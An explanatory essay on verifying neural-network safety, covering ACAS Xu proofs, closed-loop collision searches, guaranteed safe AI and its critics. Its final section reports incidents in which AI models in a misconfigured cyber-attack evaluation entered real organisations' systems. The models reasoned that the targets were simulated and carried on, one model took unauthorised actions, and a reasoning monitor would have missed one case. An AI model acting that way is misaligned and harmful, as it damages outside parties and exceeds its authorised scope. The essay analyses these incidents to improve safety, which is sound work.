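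A single complete account that worked would show that analyses of a network's parts can add up to an analysis of the whole, at least for networks of that size. A failed attempt is less decisive, because the researchers might only have chosen the wrong parts, as many of them now think they did with sparse autoencoders.

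## Does a proven network make a safe system?

Even if engineers could analyse a network's parts and combine the results into a proof that the network meets its requirements for every input, the aircraft or vehicle that uses it might still be unsafe. The best test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One group of researchers proved properties of its prototype networks, and another then checked whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice collide.

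### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is part of ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration started as a replacement for TCAS. The designers of TCAS based its rules on the geometry of encounters. For ACAS X, engineers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, then used a computer to find the advice that makes a collision least likely without disturbing pilots too often. This produced a table of scores, which for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that it might not fit on certified aircraft computers. According to Katz and colleagues, 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes can replace it.

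Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction it lies in, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects the network based on the previous advice, which has five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude, which has nine, making 45 combinations. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

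Seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
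| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. A network can therefore violate a stated property without creating a hazard. It matters more for safety whether aircraft can collide when the properties hold.

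### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft and so changes the networks' next input. To make the problem as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once. They defined a near-collision as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

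Their program works backwards from the near-collisions, like the checker that Chan and colleagues used on TCAS II. It first divides all possible near-collisions into cells, using 4 blocks of position, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 ranges of heading, 5 possibilities for the last advice, and 2 for whether the aircraft were flying level or closing in altitude:

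4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells

For each cell, the program then does the following:

1. It calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advice.
2. It runs the networks on those earlier situations to find out which of them really produce that advice.
3. It discards the others and repeats the process from the situations that remain.

If no situations remain, the aircraft can't reach that cell. If the program gets back to a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, which is where encounters begin, it has found a route from a normal start to a near-collision.

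The second step would involve infinitely many situations, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The program then only has to run the networks, not reason about their neurons, so it works for networks of any size. But a proof of safety applies only to a system that rounds its inputs this way. When the program finds a near-collision, however, it can replay the encounter with the original networks to check that it is real.

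Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system was safe, but the program usually found a near-collision within a minute. The near-collision also occurred with the original networks.

In the most worrying example, the aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (about 125 km/h), and an intruder nearly ten times as fast is approaching from behind. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the intruder would miss the aircraft by about 4,300 feet if the aircraft flew straight on. After seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the end. The aircraft turns 88 degrees into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other. No single command explains this near-collision, because each changes the heading by at most 3 degrees. None of the properties in the table above covers a fast aircraft approaching from behind.

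In another example, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. Both numbers mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. As the angle jumped, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right", a few seconds before a near-collision. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused it. This is the kind of interface problem that Leveson and Thomas describe, and a list of the network's neurons would not include it.

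Simulations would also have been enough to reject this prototype as unsafe, but they would have given a misleading picture of which conditions were dangerous. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in level flight, they found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft were closing in altitude, they found only about seven per 150 million, all with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower. The backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

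The backward search also proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. Another covers an aircraft that always flies at 200 feet per second and an intruder that always flies at 185, the speeds used in an earlier study of a simpler system. Someone who checked only those two speeds would have concluded that the system worked.

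### One decision and a sequence of decisions

Katz and colleagues' proofs show what a network advises in a given situation, but not where the aircraft will be a minute later if it keeps following the advice. To find that out, a verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft moves.

The retrained braking network has the same limitation. Suppose its sensor has a range of 100 metres and the vehicle's top speed is 30 metres per second. At top speed, the network starts to brake when the obstacle is about 91 metres away. A vehicle that slows down at a rate a needs a distance of

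v² / (2a)

to stop from speed v. On a dry road, with a = 7 metres per second squared, that is 64 metres, so the vehicle stops in time. On a wet road, with a = 4, it is 112 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. The proof that the network brakes whenever it is required to is equally valid on both roads.

A model of the vehicle's motion closes this gap only as far as its assumptions hold. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, which favoured the system. The near-collisions they found are therefore very convincing, because a system that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better with worse sensors and a less predictable intruder. The same assumptions weaken their proofs of safety, because real intruders turn. An analyst who wants a convincing proof has to assume worst-case conditions instead, and will then get false alarms.

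### Faults in the original table

The networks could also have inherited faults from the table they replaced. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table of a related version for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend rather than to turn. For each kind of advice, they identified a region of positions and speeds and proved that following the advice there can't lead to a near-collision. A computer then compared these regions with the advice at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 points.

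At about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, the table's advice could lead to a near-collision although other advice would have been safe. These figures assume that the pilot takes three seconds to react. In one case, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table advised it not to climb. It levelled off, which put it on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the encounter's timing, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

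The 2.3% is not a crash rate, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows the first advice for the rest of the encounter. ACAS X can change its advice every second and would have corrected many of these cases. The analysis also left out adjustments the system makes during flight, and it covered a different table, so it can't be used to count the faults in the ACAS Xu table. It does show that a carefully optimised table can still give unsafe advice, so a proof that a network matches its table would leave open whether the table is safe.

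### Tasks that nobody can specify exactly

Bak and Tran could search for near-collisions because a near-collision has a simple, exact definition. Many tasks that people give neural networks have no such definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

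Sometimes engineers can avoid this problem by writing the requirement for the whole system, which is also how STPA begins. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can specify safety for a self-driving car, for instance that it must not hit anyone, even when nobody can specify correct object detection. But to prove that the car meets this requirement, a verifier would need a model of what the camera might show when a person is in the road. That model would have to include what a pedestrian looks like, which is the information the engineers couldn't specify in the first place.

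Deception is harder still, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to extract beliefs from a system whose workings nobody understands. They also note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a way to prove limits on what an AI agent can do through a controlled interface, but the method does not cover truthfulness or non-deception, because they depend on what the agent's output means.

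### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that engineers can give AI systems quantitative guarantees. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example, with equations of motion as the world model, the 500-foot rule as the specification and the backward search as the verifier.

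Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that part of the specification could be learned if nobody can define it exactly. An engineer might write the rule "never come within a metre of a pedestrian" in formal logic and train a separate network to decide what counts as a pedestrian. The rule would be exact, but a proof would cover only the people the second network recognises. If that network's training data included nobody in a wheelchair, the car could hit a wheelchair user even though the proof was correct.

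Using several learned definitions would help. The specification could count something as a pedestrian if any of five networks does, so it would miss a pedestrian only if all five did. But networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Even unlimited data about people's choices usually doesn't determine exactly what they want. A measure that normally tracks harm may also stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a medical adviser that had to keep hospital admissions low could meet its target by discouraging sick people from going to hospital.

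The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then

probability that the system is really safe ≥ (1 − ε)^n

With one step per second and ε = 1 in a million, the system has at least a 99.6% probability of staying safe for an hour, which would be a useful guarantee for many purposes. The airliner standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require ε to be below about 3 in 10 trillion, a figure that would be hard to justify for a model of traffic or human behaviour. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) also warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use.

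In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects, much as Leveson does, that proofs cover only formal models. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but that check did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He adds that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

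Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 won't melt. Monitors can also check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a safer controller. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down.

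This answer works well for aircraft, because an analyst can let the intruder make any turn it is physically capable of and may still prove something useful. It works badly for conversation, because a model that allows for every possible reaction to a sentence would count almost every sentence as dangerous. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could produce a safe overestimate of human psychology, which the essay doesn't explain.

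Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls it "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower aim, machines that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. That is much more realistic because somebody can write the list, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on it.

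The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple works, funds research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned competition to choose a dedicated machine-learning team, partly because frontier models had exceeded its expectations. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce formally verified artifacts. The programme also funds work on modelling more kinds of system. The change in direction is sensible now that AI can write many of the proofs, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't determine what counts as harm.

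### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a failure of a whole system. Anthropic gives its models exercises with fictional targets to test how well they can attack computers. In these exercises, the prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the environment, knew this, and the models entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models.

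Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe everything they reached was simulated. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was reckless. When researchers replayed one incident and gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that its target was real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

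Anthropic's reports don't include an FMEA, a formal proof or an STPA of the tests. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, made in hindsight.

A part-by-part analysis could have found the misconfiguration. The barrier between the test machines and the internet has a clear purpose, so an FMEA would include a row such as "barrier leaves internet access open", with the effect "model can reach real systems". Judging the severity would have been harder, because an analyst who expected the model to stop at the first sign of a real target might have rated the effect as minor. Anthropic had already reported milder cases of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, so an analyst could have listed those too. But recklessness does no outside harm while the barrier holds, so an analyst who considered one failure at a time could have underrated both rows. The combination was dangerous even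 without a complete malfunction of the model, because its instructions were to attack.

A proof about the computer network's actual settings could have caught the open connection. "No path leads from this machine to the internet" is an exact requirement that a computer can check against those settings. A proof about the intended settings would have been correct but useless, like a proof that the Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements. Proving limits on the model's official tools might not have helped either. *Containment Verification* excludes from its guarantee any network access that bypasses the controlled interface. The model itself could not have been verified against a specification, because nobody has one that separates a real company from a realistic imitation.

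An analyst using STPA would have started from the loss, damage to an outside organisation, and asked when the command to start a test could lead to it. One such case is when the test machines can reach the internet. The analyst would then have asked how the people giving the command would know that they could. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the machines were isolated, but no check showed whether they were, and each company could have assumed that the other had made sure. The analyst could then have written constraints: check every connection before a test, monitor the test while it runs, and tell the model which systems it may attack. Anthropic's own list of measures that might have prevented the incidents is very similar.

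STPA therefore seems to fit these incidents best, because it covers the misunderstanding between the companies as well as the open connection. That is easy to judge once the cause is known. An STPA could also have produced the scenario "the model continues although there are signs that its target is real", but Anthropic needed experiments to show how likely this was. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

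Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This supports the case for guards, since a simple barrier would have worked whatever the model did. A more complicated guard might have failed. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Isolation also isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers there had deliberately given it internet access, so a proof that the barrier worked would have been irrelevant.

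### Evidence that would settle the question

Closed-loop proofs for systems in everyday use would be the strongest evidence that verification can make a system safe, and not just a network. The proofs would have to cover the networks as they actually run, with noisy sensors and unpredictable people or aircraft nearby. Engineers would also need to record every loss and near miss for years and check what went wrong. If nearly all of them happened when a monitor had already reported that an assumption of the proof no longer held, the proofs would be working as intended. If losses and near misses often happened while all the stated assumptions and properties held, that would support Leveson's view that the main problem is in the requirements.

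For systems that nobody can specify exactly, a record of predictions would be more practical. Before a system goes into use, separate teams could do an FMEA, an STPA and whatever proofs are feasible, and deposit the results. After an incident, reviewers who don't know which team made which prediction could judge which predictions matched it. Each team would have to limit or rank its predictions, because a thousand vague scenarios would match almost any incident.

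AI companies now have enough incidents to start such a record. Anthropic has searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like these and found four, which it says its pre-release tests did not anticipate. It had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Identifying that combination in advance would have been better evidence for a method of analysis than any explanation written afterwards.
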